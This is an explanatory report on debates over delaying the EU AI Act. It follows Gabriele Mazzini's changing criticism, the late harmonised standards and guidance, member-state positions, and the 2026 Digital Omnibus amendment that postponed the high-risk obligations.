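# Gabriele Mazzini on delaying the EU AI Act

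## The AI Act's deadlines and the standards that were late

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with companies having to obey some parts from 2025 and others only years later. By the spring of 2025 it was clear that several of the documents explaining how to comply would be late, and that some would come out after the obligations they explained had begun to apply. Governments, companies and campaigners disagreed about whether to keep the schedule anyway or "stop the clock", which meant amending the law to delay the obligations without changing their content.

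One participant in that argument, Gabriele Mazzini, was lead author of the proposal for the law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in 2021. According to IESE Insight's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview he gave in the summer of 2024, he started working for the EU in 2001 and left in 2009 for a master's degree in the United States, where he stayed to work for the Millennium Villages Project, a development programme that brought new technology to poor communities. He returned to Europe in 2017 and joined the Commission. He left in July 2024, later became an affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and went on to criticise the law in public.

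### Risk levels and original dates

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the second level, only if the systems meet a set of requirements. The third level carries disclosure duties, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine. Most AI falls into the fourth level, which has few or no requirements.

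A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring. Annex I lists the EU's product-safety laws. AI that works as a safety component in a product covered by those laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate chapter. Mazzini's original draft had no rules for them, and Parliament and the Council of national governments added the chapter after ChatGPT appeared.

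The original timetable had four main dates. The prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 and the obligations for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The requirements for Annex III uses were to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products on 2 August 2027. *AI Act State of Play* (Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues, 2026) gives recruitment screening as an example of the August 2026 group and lifts as an example of the August 2027 group. Most of the dispute over delay concerned the last two dates, which a 2026 amendment moved. Mazzini told IESE Insight that most of the Act's provisions deal with high-risk systems and that these provisions place the greatest burden on companies.

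### How a harmonised standard works

The high-risk requirements are short and general, and Mazzini has said this was deliberate. The drafters wanted to regulate without fixing technical details in law, so they kept the requirements "fairly high level" and left the details to standards. A late standard therefore leaves a larger gap in this law than in one that spelled out its own tests.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might train it on records of past hiring. If the people who made those hiring decisions favoured men, the software may learn to do the same. Article 10 of the Act, on data governance, obliges the company to use training, validation and testing data of adequate quality, to examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them. It does not specify which groups to compare, which statistical measure to use, or how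 large a difference between groups is unacceptable. A harmonised standard is supposed to turn Article 10 into requirements that an engineer can carry out and an auditor can check.

The process starts with a formal request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Both can refuse it. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects. One is the governance and quality of datasets, for which the standard must cover every element of Article 10. The Commission also asked for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

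A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, then writes the text. Its secretariat described the work to national officials in September 2025, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Participants come from more than 20 countries and include companies, researchers, consumer representatives and campaign groups, who have to agree on the content. Staff of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, sit in the working groups and comment on whether drafts meet the request. Once a draft is mature, the national bodies put it out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry. The ordinary procedure then requires a formal vote before publication.

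Publication alone gives a standard no legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission next reviews the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has its reference printed in the EU's Official Journal. Each standard must include an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any gaps, because following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the requirements it covers. If our software company follows a cited standard on datasets, a supervisory authority must presume that the company meets the parts of Article 10 that the standard covers. The authority then has the burden of proving otherwise.

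Standards are voluntary, and the legal duty exists without them. A company may satisfy Article 10 in its own way, and must do so if no standard exists. It then picks its own bias tests, records its reasons, and accepts the risk that an authority will later find the tests inadequate. Adam Leon Smith, in a 2025 newsletter on the standards, called this route more complex and more costly. The maker of a hiring tool could therefore still comply without the standards, but compliance was more expensive and less certain. Much of the dispute over delay is about how much weight to give those difficulties.

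Harmonised standards are voluntary, but for some products the alternative is an outside assessment. Certain product-safety laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or an official substitute, covering all the high-risk requirements. With no standards to apply, it must pay for an outside assessment. Smith points to a precedent in the Radio Equipment Directive, where the lack of standards on certain cybersecurity duties forced nearly all manufacturers to plan for outside assessors until the standards arrived in 2025.

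Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", as an official substitute for standards. It can do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, provided that no suitable standard is in the Official Journal or likely to appear there within a reasonable time. Following a common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. The Act therefore already contained a remedy for late standards other than delay, but the common specifications were late too. The recitals to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite the "delayed availability" of both standards and common specifications among the reasons for moving the dates.

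### What was late, and where it stands

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. Companies would then have had about sixteen months with the finished standards before the Annex III requirements applied. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The expected date moved to August 2025, but in April 2025 CEN and CENELEC told Euronews that the standards would probably not be complete until 2026 (Kroet, 2025). Later that month a Commission spokesperson said the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were not ready, according to a second article by Kroet (2025).

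On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the 2023 request with a new one and set the deadline at 31 August 2025. That date is hard to explain as planning, because it was less than ten weeks away and the drafters had already said they would not finish in 2025. The Commission also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work programme, so the programme was due only about a week before the work itself. Accounts of the delay cite both April 2025, the original deadline, and August 2025, the revised one. The committee's slides give the revised deadline as August 2026, but the text of the Commission's decision contradicts them.

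The secretariat said the standards were late because they are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Smith argues that, in some areas, the Commission also asked for standards where no settled practice existed. He lists earlier EU laws whose standards ran late, including those on medical devices and machinery, and mentions a cement standard whose revision had gone on for more than a decade. That history suggests that the two-year schedule for AI was optimistic from the start and that the delay was not simply bad luck.

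In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, which included skipping the formal vote for key drafts. Each stage removed gives outsiders one fewer chance to object. A complainant had already been pressing the Commission since December 2024 about transparency at the two bodies and about who sits on JTC 21, according to a case file of the European Ombudsman, the office that investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to ensure greater transparency in the drafting, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

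The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a specification for quality management, meaning how a company that provides AI systems organises its procedures and responsibilities. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The Annex III requirements were originally due to begin on 2 August, so companies would have started without any cited standard. EN 18286 also does little to help the seller of hiring software that is worried about its training data, because datasets are a separate item in the Commission's request.

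Other central standards were still drafts in 2026. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the cybersecurity standard both went out for enquiry in May. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard. Its entry *prEN 18229-1* gives a date of 30 May 2027 for the standard on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace the logging standard would gain legal effect around the end of August 2027, roughly three months before the postponed start of the Annex III rules. Even this may be optimistic, because the same catalogue entry shows that the logging draft was due to go to enquiry in February 2025 and went fifteen months late.

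Companies also lacked guidance on whether their systems were high-risk at all, which they had to determine before applying any standard. Software that ranks job applicants clearly is, but a tool that performs a narrow clerical task within recruitment is harder to classify, because the Act exempts certain systems of that sort. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. A week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, signalled that they might be late, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, about eleven weeks before the original August date. The compliance firm Secure Privacy notes that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the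 final version will leave some doubt, because the guidelines are not binding and the draft text, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), reserves authoritative interpretation for the EU's Court of Justice.

The Act required a code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they meet their obligations, by 2 May 2025. It appeared on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the obligations began. The obligations still applied on 2 August 2025 as planned, and the Commission has since endorsed the code. This is a precedent for keeping to a date when the guidance comes late, but a limited one, because the Commission's power to fine providers of these models started only a year later. Following the code also gives a provider less than following a harmonised standard would,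 because the code carries no presumption of conformity.

The member states were late too. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise the Act within its borders and that would approve the outside bodies that assess certain systems. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) described delays in naming both the authorities and the assessment bodies as critical bottlenecks. The problem persisted in July 2026, when Parliament and Council gave the delay in setting up national authorities as one of their reasons for changing the dates. As a stopgap, they also allowed bodies already approved under certain product-safety laws to assess high-risk AI, on some conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026 while they apply for approval under the AI Act.

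## What Mazzini said about delay in 2025

Mazzini was already criticising the AI Act in 2024. That August, Bloomberg reported his view that the regulatory bar might be too high and his fear that legal uncertainty would paralyse European firms, to the benefit of large American ones. In *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Androuët (2024) put these remarks to the Commission from the European Parliament and asked whether it felt the same. But in November 2024, Mazzini said it was no time to panic in an interview for business leaders, Aurora Live's *Gabriele Mazzini* (2024).

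On 3 September 2025, the podcast SHIFT released another older interview, in which Mazzini links his departure from the Commission to his worries about implementation and European competitiveness. According to the notes to *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2025), the conversation took place in Vienna and first ran in 2024, so it is not evidence of what he thought in 2025.

### January to April: clearer and narrower rules

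At the start of 2025, Mazzini complained mainly about the Act's drafting. The January issue of the Taiwanese magazine Global Views Monthly carried an interview with him, excerpted in TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*. He said that political pressure and the parliamentary calendar had produced a hasty and careless text, and that he could not make sense of some provisions when he reread them for a paper he was writing. The article's examples include the terms "substantial modification" and "safety component". A high-risk system that is substantially modified after its sale needs a new assessment, but it is unclear when a system that keeps learning has changed enough to need one. The term "safety component" determines whether AI inside a lift or a machine is high-risk.

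Mazzini thought these grey areas would be hardest on small firms and on people without legal training. He argued that good regulation does not hold back innovation, but that investment slows when a law is difficult to interpret and follow. At this point he wanted clarity, and the article reports no call to postpone or withdraw anything.

Mazzini's fullest statement of the spring appeared in two parts, on 11 March and 1 April, on the website of Brighteye Ventures, an investment fund that had asked him what the Act meant for start-ups. Spence wrote up the answers in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, in the first person as Mazzini's own words. The text is close to a direct statement, but it was edited, and the fund's readers had an interest in lighter rules for small companies.

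In the first part, Mazzini made his plainest remark of the year about missing standards while discussing software for hiring and evaluating staff, the kind of product sold by the company in the earlier example. He thought there were good reasons to treat such software as high-risk, and mentioned an Amazon recruitment tool as an example of how it can introduce bias. He said most of the requirements reflected the latest thinking when the Commission wrote them, but he was less sure that they were specific enough for so many different applications. He said start-ups and smaller firms might struggle to meet them, especially without harmonised standards, and some might decide not to build such products.

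Mazzini criticised the structure of the law here rather than asking for more time. He said that a more adaptive, sector-by-sector approach could have eased the problem if regulators coordinated well. This might work because a rule written only for recruitment could name the groups to compare and the tests to run, leaving less for a standards committee to settle. A standard on datasets under the Act has to serve a tool that ranks CVs, a tool that marks exams and a medical device. Mazzini still assumed that the Act would apply, and said its success would depend on how authorities enforced it and how quickly legislators adapted it if it did not work as expected.

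In the second part, as Spence recorded it, he said he would have started with a few clear high-risk uses and built up the system of supervision step by step, testing it along the way. He also wanted "real, courageous exemptions" for small and medium-sized companies. The Act offers them cheaper assessments, simpler forms, dedicated contact channels and "sandboxes", in which a company tests its system under an authority's supervision. These measures help small firms comply, but none of them changes the burden much. Mazzini would have preferred to exempt companies with turnover below a set threshold from certain duties.

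Mazzini conceded that small companies can build harmful systems, which is a real difficulty for the proposal. A five-person firm can sell a hiring tool that ranks as many applicants as a large competitor's, and an applicant it wrongly rejects is harmed just as much. He thought a tiered scheme could make the rules proportionate without sacrificing safety, but that depends on which duties he would lift, and he did not specify them.

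He also said he still believed in regulating AI and that trust and innovation could go together, but in the same text he called the EU's model too rigid and bureaucratic to adjust. This is hard to reconcile with his hope, published three weeks earlier, that legislators would adapt the Act quickly. Both parts came from one discussion, so this was probably an unresolved tension rather than a change of mind. His position could next move toward larger remedies, since those are all that remain for someone who gives up on adjusting a law. He did not ask for a postponement in either part.

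### August: counting the unfinished work

On 22 August 2025 Mazzini spoke in Zurich to Digitalswitzerland, a Swiss association that promotes digital technology. In his slides, *EU AI Act* (2025), he counted more than 70 follow-up items that the Act left for the Commission to carry out or oversee, on top of the laws and authorities that each member state had to provide. The items included harmonised standards, nine sets of guidelines, five templates, the codes of practice for general-purpose models, and 24 "empowerments", provisions that allow the Commission to adopt further legal acts.

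Twelve of the empowerments are for delegated acts, which let the Commission amend or supplement certain parts of the law, for example by adding a new use to the high-risk list. The other twelve are for implementing acts, which set detailed rules for applying the law uniformly across the EU, such as the common specifications that can be used where standards are missing.

The total may overstate the Commission's work, because it includes powers the Commission may never need to use. Global Views Monthly cited another count, compiled by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It listed 130 pending tasks for the Commission and its AI Office, 39 of which required secondary legislation. Either figure is a heavy load for an office that expected to employ just over 140 people.

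Mazzini also gave page counts for the documents already published. The guidelines on prohibited practices had 135 pages, those on the definition of AI had 13, and those on general-purpose models had 35. The code of practice had more than 50 pages, and the template for summarising a model's training content had 13. Together they total over 240 pages, compared with 144 for the Act in the Official Journal. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk had not yet been published.

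He put these figures under the heading "Complexity does not stop at legislative level", which links the workload to the way legislators designed the law. A law that covers hiring, education, policing and medical devices at once can only state its requirements in general terms, so other documents have to supply the detail. Each of these has its own drafters, consultation and approval procedure, while the Act fixes the dates on which companies must comply. The more documents the law needs, the more often one of them will be finished after the obligation it explains takes effect. On this view, the late standards were a predictable result of the Act's design, and faster work by CEN and CENELEC would have solved only part of the problem.

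Much of that design was Mazzini's own. His slides describe the Commission's 2021 proposal as 99% product legislation, built on harmonised standards, and the Commission first requested those standards before Parliament had adopted its position. The late standards that caused most of the trouble therefore belong to the part of the Act that he designed. He blamed the later negotiations for adding prohibitions, high-risk uses, duties for organisations that use AI systems, layers of supervision, and rules for general-purpose models that left essential details to a code of practice. These additions increased the number of documents needed, but a law much closer to his draft would still have required a standard on datasets that was not ready.

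Another slide, on the state of the debate in Europe, has only the words "Simplification" and "Stop-the-clock" as its text. Mazzini raised both subjects with his audience, but the slides do not show what he thought of either, so it would be wrong to cite them as support for a postponement.

In the last part of the talk, Mazzini asked how people should think about AI regulation today. He listed difficulties with having an AI law at all, the first being that it regulates a technology with uses across the whole economy, when he wrote that the use is what matters. He added that other EU law already applied to AI, that expertise was limited and that the field was moving fast. In April he had treated the Act's breadth as a mistake in carrying out a worthwhile idea, but by August he was asking whether the idea itself was right.

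### September: stop it, or change it substantially

Three weeks later, on 12 September, the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ) published an interview in German in which he went much further. The two English accounts used here are second-hand and come from critics of the Act. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a post on the blog Silicon Continent, translates several passages. *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, by Erixon, the director of a free-trade think tank, paraphrases the interview. Erixon's account is the less reliable of the two on details, because it dates the launch of ChatGPT to early 2024, more than a year too late.

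In Silicon Continent's translation, Mazzini wanted the EU to "stop it and undo what already applies", or else to "change it substantially". The first option goes well beyond a postponement, because it would have removed rules that companies were already following. By September 2025 the prohibitions had applied for seven months and the obligations for general-purpose models for about six weeks, and postponing the high-risk rules would have left both in place. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had the high-risk stage in mind when he joined the calls for a pause four days later (Nugent, 2025, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*). Neither account reports whether Mazzini wanted to undo all the rules already in force, including the ban on social scoring.

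The second option is milder and similar to what Mazzini had said in April. Silicon Continent presents the two options as alternatives, but Erixon's paraphrase makes them a sequence, in which the EU halts implementation and then makes a better regulation, if it needs one at all. Reporting only that Mazzini wanted the Act stopped leaves out half of the translated sentence.

He also said that he now had doubts about "whether AI technology should be regulated at all". In April he had said that he still believed in regulating AI, so this looks like a reversal, and the word "now" suggests that he saw it as a change. The change may be smaller than it appears, because he also said it would have been better to close specific gaps in the law than to bet on a single sweeping law, and closing gaps would still regulate what people do with AI. Read with the August slides, the remark most naturally expresses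 doubt about laws that regulate the technology itself, more than opposition to any rules on its use. He had thought since the winter that the Act was too broad and too complex, but his proposed remedy had changed greatly, from exemptions and a narrower scope to withdrawing rules already in force. Neither account reports what changed his mind.

Both accounts stress one reason, the rush after ChatGPT. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, about a week before the Council was due to settle its position on the Act. In Silicon Continent's summary, its sudden appearance created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and later that year the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke publicly about a risk of human extinction.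 The terms of both Parliament and Commission were due to end in 2024, and politicians wanted a law to show voters before then. They added a chapter on general-purpose models to a nearly finished text instead of starting a separate, slower process. They did not rework the risk categories, which the Commission had devised before such models were widely used. Negotiators announced a deal on 8 December 2023.

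Mazzini had told Global Views Monthly much the same in January, saying that the chapter would never have existed without ChatGPT. His account is credible, since he was there at the time and the dates support it, but it explains only part of the Act. Silicon Continent, which shares his dislike of the law, points out that the high-risk categories and the elaborate system of supervision predate the rush. Erixon also rejects the idea that the general-purpose rules are the whole problem, and sees flaws in the Act's basic legal concepts. The rush does little to explain the delays that companies were complaining about, because the missing standards belonged to the older high-risk chapter.

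He prefers closing gaps for a different reason, which is that much EU law already applies to AI. The August slides list rules on online platforms, product liability, product safety, machinery, cybersecurity, platform work and consumer credit. In March he had applied the same reasoning to the Act's ban on recognising emotions in schools and workplaces, which he thought unnecessary because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already governs profiling. For hiring software, the approach would mean starting with the EU laws that forbid employers to discriminate and identifying what they miss. One possible gap is that a rejected applicant cannot see how the software ranked her, and so cannot show that it treated her unfairly. A short law could give her access to that information, but it would not make the seller test the software before anyone used it, which was the main purpose of the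 high-risk rules in Mazzini's own proposal.

The NZZ interview is Mazzini's latest dated statement on delaying the AI Act found in a search of the web and news, which did not cover his LinkedIn posts. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI almost ten weeks later, on 19 November 2025. The search found no comment from him on that proposal, the May 2026 agreement or the final law. His September remarks don't make clear whether he would have welcomed the Omnibus as a first step or dismissed it as too little.

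### From late standards to a stopped law

The lateness of the standards does not by itself support what Mazzini asked for in September. The extra cost and uncertainty are a reason to do something until the standards arrive, but several remedies would address them. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from an association of technology companies, cites missing standards, guidance and authorities as grounds for postponing the high-risk rules. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a network of digital-rights groups, responds to much the same problem by calling for guidance, resources and enforcement. Neither remedy requires the EU to undo anything already in force, such as the ban on social scoring, which never depended on a harmonised standard.

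Mazzini's conclusion also depends on the premise that the Act is too badly designed for finished standards to fix. If CEN and CENELEC had delivered all the standards by their first deadline, in April 2025, the seller of hiring software would know how to test its training data. But it would still have no exemption for its size, it would have to reconcile the Act with the GDPR, and it would not know when a product update counts as a substantial modification. A standards committee cannot settle these questions, because they concern what the law means and whom it covers. Nearly everything Mazzini complained about between January and April would remain, which suggests that his case never depended on the delay.

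The premise has some independent support. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an interview-based white paper from autumn 2025, reports that small and medium-sized firms often find it hard to work out which rules apply to a particular use and how to show compliance under several laws at once. Overlaps with the laws on medical devices, machinery and financial services caused particular trouble. Better standards might reduce that confusion, but only legislators can remove the overlaps.

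The delay itself is weaker evidence of bad design. Smith lists earlier EU laws whose standards were also late, including those on medical devices and machinery, so the delay may reflect the EU's usual method and an optimistic timetable more than a fault specific to the AI Act. Smith's other observation, that the Commission asked for standards in areas without settled practice, helps Mazzini's argument more because it fits his view that the EU tried to set fixed rules for a technology that was still changing and that few people understood well.

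Even if the premise is right, it supports changing the law more clearly than stopping it. Erixon, who thinks the Act is deeply flawed, calls the demand for a pause awkward because a pause improves nothing. He accepts that extra time could produce clearer guidance and reassure investors, but doubts that one or two years would be enough. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) also argues that a delay leaves the rules just as rigid, and recommends adding ways to track the law's effects and revise it. Mazzini had hoped for something similar in March.

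Stopping the Act would be the better choice only if keeping it in force during a rewrite did more harm than good. Mazzini's evidence concerns the costs of keeping it, especially to small companies. But people would lose protection while the Act was stopped, and in March he had accepted that hiring software can discriminate and that there were good reasons to treat it as high-risk. Neither account of the September interview reports how he weighed that loss.

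## The case for a limited delay and the Digital Omnibus

Most of those who asked the EU for more time in 2025 wanted to keep the AI Act but postpone some of its obligations, mainly because companies could not plan for requirements whose technical meaning was still unsettled. Unlike Mazzini's argument, this one would no longer apply once usable standards existed.

Suppose a company that sells hiring software is preparing in early 2026 for obligations that take effect that August. There is no standard yet on how to check its training data for bias, so it compares the shares of men and women whom the software shortlists, and builds its tests and documentation around that comparison. If a standard published in 2027 calls for a different measure, or for comparisons by age as well, the company has to rerun the analysis, perhaps collect new data, and rewrite its documentation. A large company can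 afford to do the work twice, but a small one may drop the product, or do the minimum and hope that no authority objects, which does little for job applicants.

Companies also need time to apply a standard once it exists. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, estimates that this takes at least 12 months from the date the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal. The Commission's first timetable allowed a similar period, about sixteen months.

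The argument supports a fairly narrow delay. The high-risk requirements depend on harmonised standards, so they would wait until companies have had a fair chance to apply those standards. The argument is weaker for work that a company can do without a standard, such as checking whether its training data includes enough women to make any testing possible.

Talk of a pause can also lead governments to put off naming their supervisory authorities, and the lack of authorities then strengthens the case for a pause. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, called this a "vicious circle" after holding a round table with regulators and national officials in September 2025, according to Stieffatre in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

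### Requests for more time, June to October 2025

Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, put the idea to ministers on 6 June. Its note for the meeting, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), presents simplification as a way to reduce burdens, particularly on smaller firms. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* that Poland proposed delaying the dates of the AI Act and other digital laws where technical standards were not yet available. The EU had already used this method for its sustainability rules.

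Dariusz Standerski, the Polish deputy minister who promoted the idea, told the regulatory news service MLex that some people feared a date that depended on a condition would never come, while others thought a short postponement, such as six months, would leave everyone in the same situation. The choice between a condition and a fixed date came up again in the Omnibus negotiations.

Jan Kavalírek, a Czech deputy minister, went further and suggested postponing every part of the Act not yet in place by two years, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, was more cautious. He supported simplification but said it was "not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the ministers that the EU "should not rule out" postponing some parts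 if standards and guidelines were not ready in time. She also warned that the discussion itself had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage.

On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, published a letter to the Commission's president. The text on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative urges a two-year "clock-stop". According to Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, this covered both the high-risk obligations and those for general-purpose models, which were to begin a month later. Late guidance is a weak justification for the second request. Providers of general-purpose models, including Mistral, were waiting for a code of practice that came out a week after the letter. The signatories also wanted the two years for "further simplification", so they expected the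 law to change during the pause.

Draghi's request of 16 September was narrower. According to Kroet and Genovese, in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, he said that the first rules, including the prohibitions, had "landed without major complications", and that codes of practice and Commission guidelines had clarified responsibilities. He wanted only the high-risk stage to wait, "until we better understand the drawbacks". That condition is harder to verify than Poland's, which anyone can check by looking for a standard in the Official Journal. People will disagree about when they understand a law's drawbacks well enough, so a pause on Draghi's terms has no natural end.

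Denmark, which took over the Council presidency in July, kept to the argument about standards. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said on 10 October that companies lacked the right guidelines and standards, and asked, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" She blamed the authorities for not being ready. Stieffatre lists the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as other supporters of a pause. Some governments at the September round table wanted any pause to be limited and targeted.

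CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems* describes a smaller step that Poland also proposed, in a separate paper. Authorities would keep their supervisory powers over high-risk systems, but the EU would suspend fines for six to twelve months. The seller of hiring software would still have had to examine its data from August 2026, and an authority could have asked to see the results, but the company would not have paid a fine for choosing the wrong test. This deals with the legal risk and leaves applicants better protected than a postponement would, but it does not help a company that has to redo its work when the standard arrives.

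### The Commission's change of position

On 4 July, the day after the company letter, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". In the transcript, the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he explains that Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into the law, and that the Commission's job was to enforce it. But the Commission can also propose amendments, and in the same answer Regnier mentioned a simplification omnibus, a package amending several laws at once, planned for later that year. According to the IAPP, another spokesperson said all options were still open in that context.

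A reporter at the briefing asked about an interview in which Virkkunen had apparently said that the standards would be ready the next month and that the Commission would then decide about a delay. She had apparently also said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The reporter pointed out that nobody expected final standards before the summer of 2026. Regnier said that the standards would be ready "when they will be ready" and gave no timetable.

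By autumn, the standards had missed their revised August deadline, which met the condition Virkkunen had set in June. But in October, Stieffatre still found the Commission reluctant to reopen the issue. On 19 November, it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk rules. According to Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, the Commission attributed the postponement to poor implementation by member states and companies' need for time to adapt.

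The Commission was also under foreign pressure. Kroet and Genovese reported that US President Donald Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies. The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate. How much the threat influenced the proposal is unclear, and the missed deadlines are enough to explain why the Commission changed its position.

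### The proposed mechanism

Under the proposal, the Commission would first adopt a decision confirming that adequate tools existed to support compliance. The obligations for Annex III systems would begin six months after that decision, and those for AI in Annex I products twelve months after it. Without a decision, they would begin in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the availability of standards alone would not have started these periods. The Commission could also have relied on common specifications or official guidance instead of waiting for standards, according to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*.

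In principle, this answered both worries Standerski had described. The condition tied the start to readiness, and the latest dates prevented an indefinite delay. But companies could not have planned around a fixed date. If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 December 2026, the seller of hiring software would have had to comply by 1 June 2027, with only six months' warning. DIGITALEUROPE accepted the principle of linking the rules to standards but objected to leaving the dates to a Commission assessment. It wanted December 2027 and August 2028 as the defaults.

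An early start was perhaps never likely. To bring the Annex III date forward, the Commission would have had to adopt its decision before June 2027, and the logging standard is not due until the end of May. If the Commission had insisted on a full set of cited standards, the latest date would have applied anyway. The mechanism would have mattered only if the Commission had accepted less than that, and companies could not know what it would accept.

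The proposal also had to become law before 2 August 2026. Otherwise the Annex III requirements would have taken effect on the original date, and companies would have had to comply with rules that legislators were about to postpone.

### What Parliament and the Council adopted

On 7 May 2026, negotiators agreed to drop the mechanism and fix the dates. Kerr-Shaw and colleagues called the agreement broadly similar to the Commission's proposal, but fixed dates are considerably better for a company drawing up a budget. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the Commission no power to bring the dates forward.

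| Obligation | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | Six months' grace | 2 December 2026 |

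Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The liberal Renew group and three groups on the right thought it simplified too little, while the Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act. The Council adopted it on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III requirements would have begun.

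The new dates may still be too early by the industry's measure. DIGITALEUROPE considers twelve months with a standard necessary. Companies will have had almost fourteen with the quality management standard, but perhaps only three with the one on logging. Legislators told the Commission in a recital to have supporting measures in place "in due time", but set no consequence for failure. Further requests for delay in 2027 would not be surprising.

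By postponing the high-risk rules, the amendment also lets some products avoid them. Under Article 111, the rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. According to a recital, one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting Article 10, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale. The exemption may not last long in practice because most software changes often, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

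According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, negotiators also reversed two relaxations the Commission had proposed. A company that sells a system for a sensitive use but considers it exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in an EU database, though with less information than before. Companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary. The timeline gives December 2027 as the new deadline for national sandboxes, but the regulation sets 2 August 2027.

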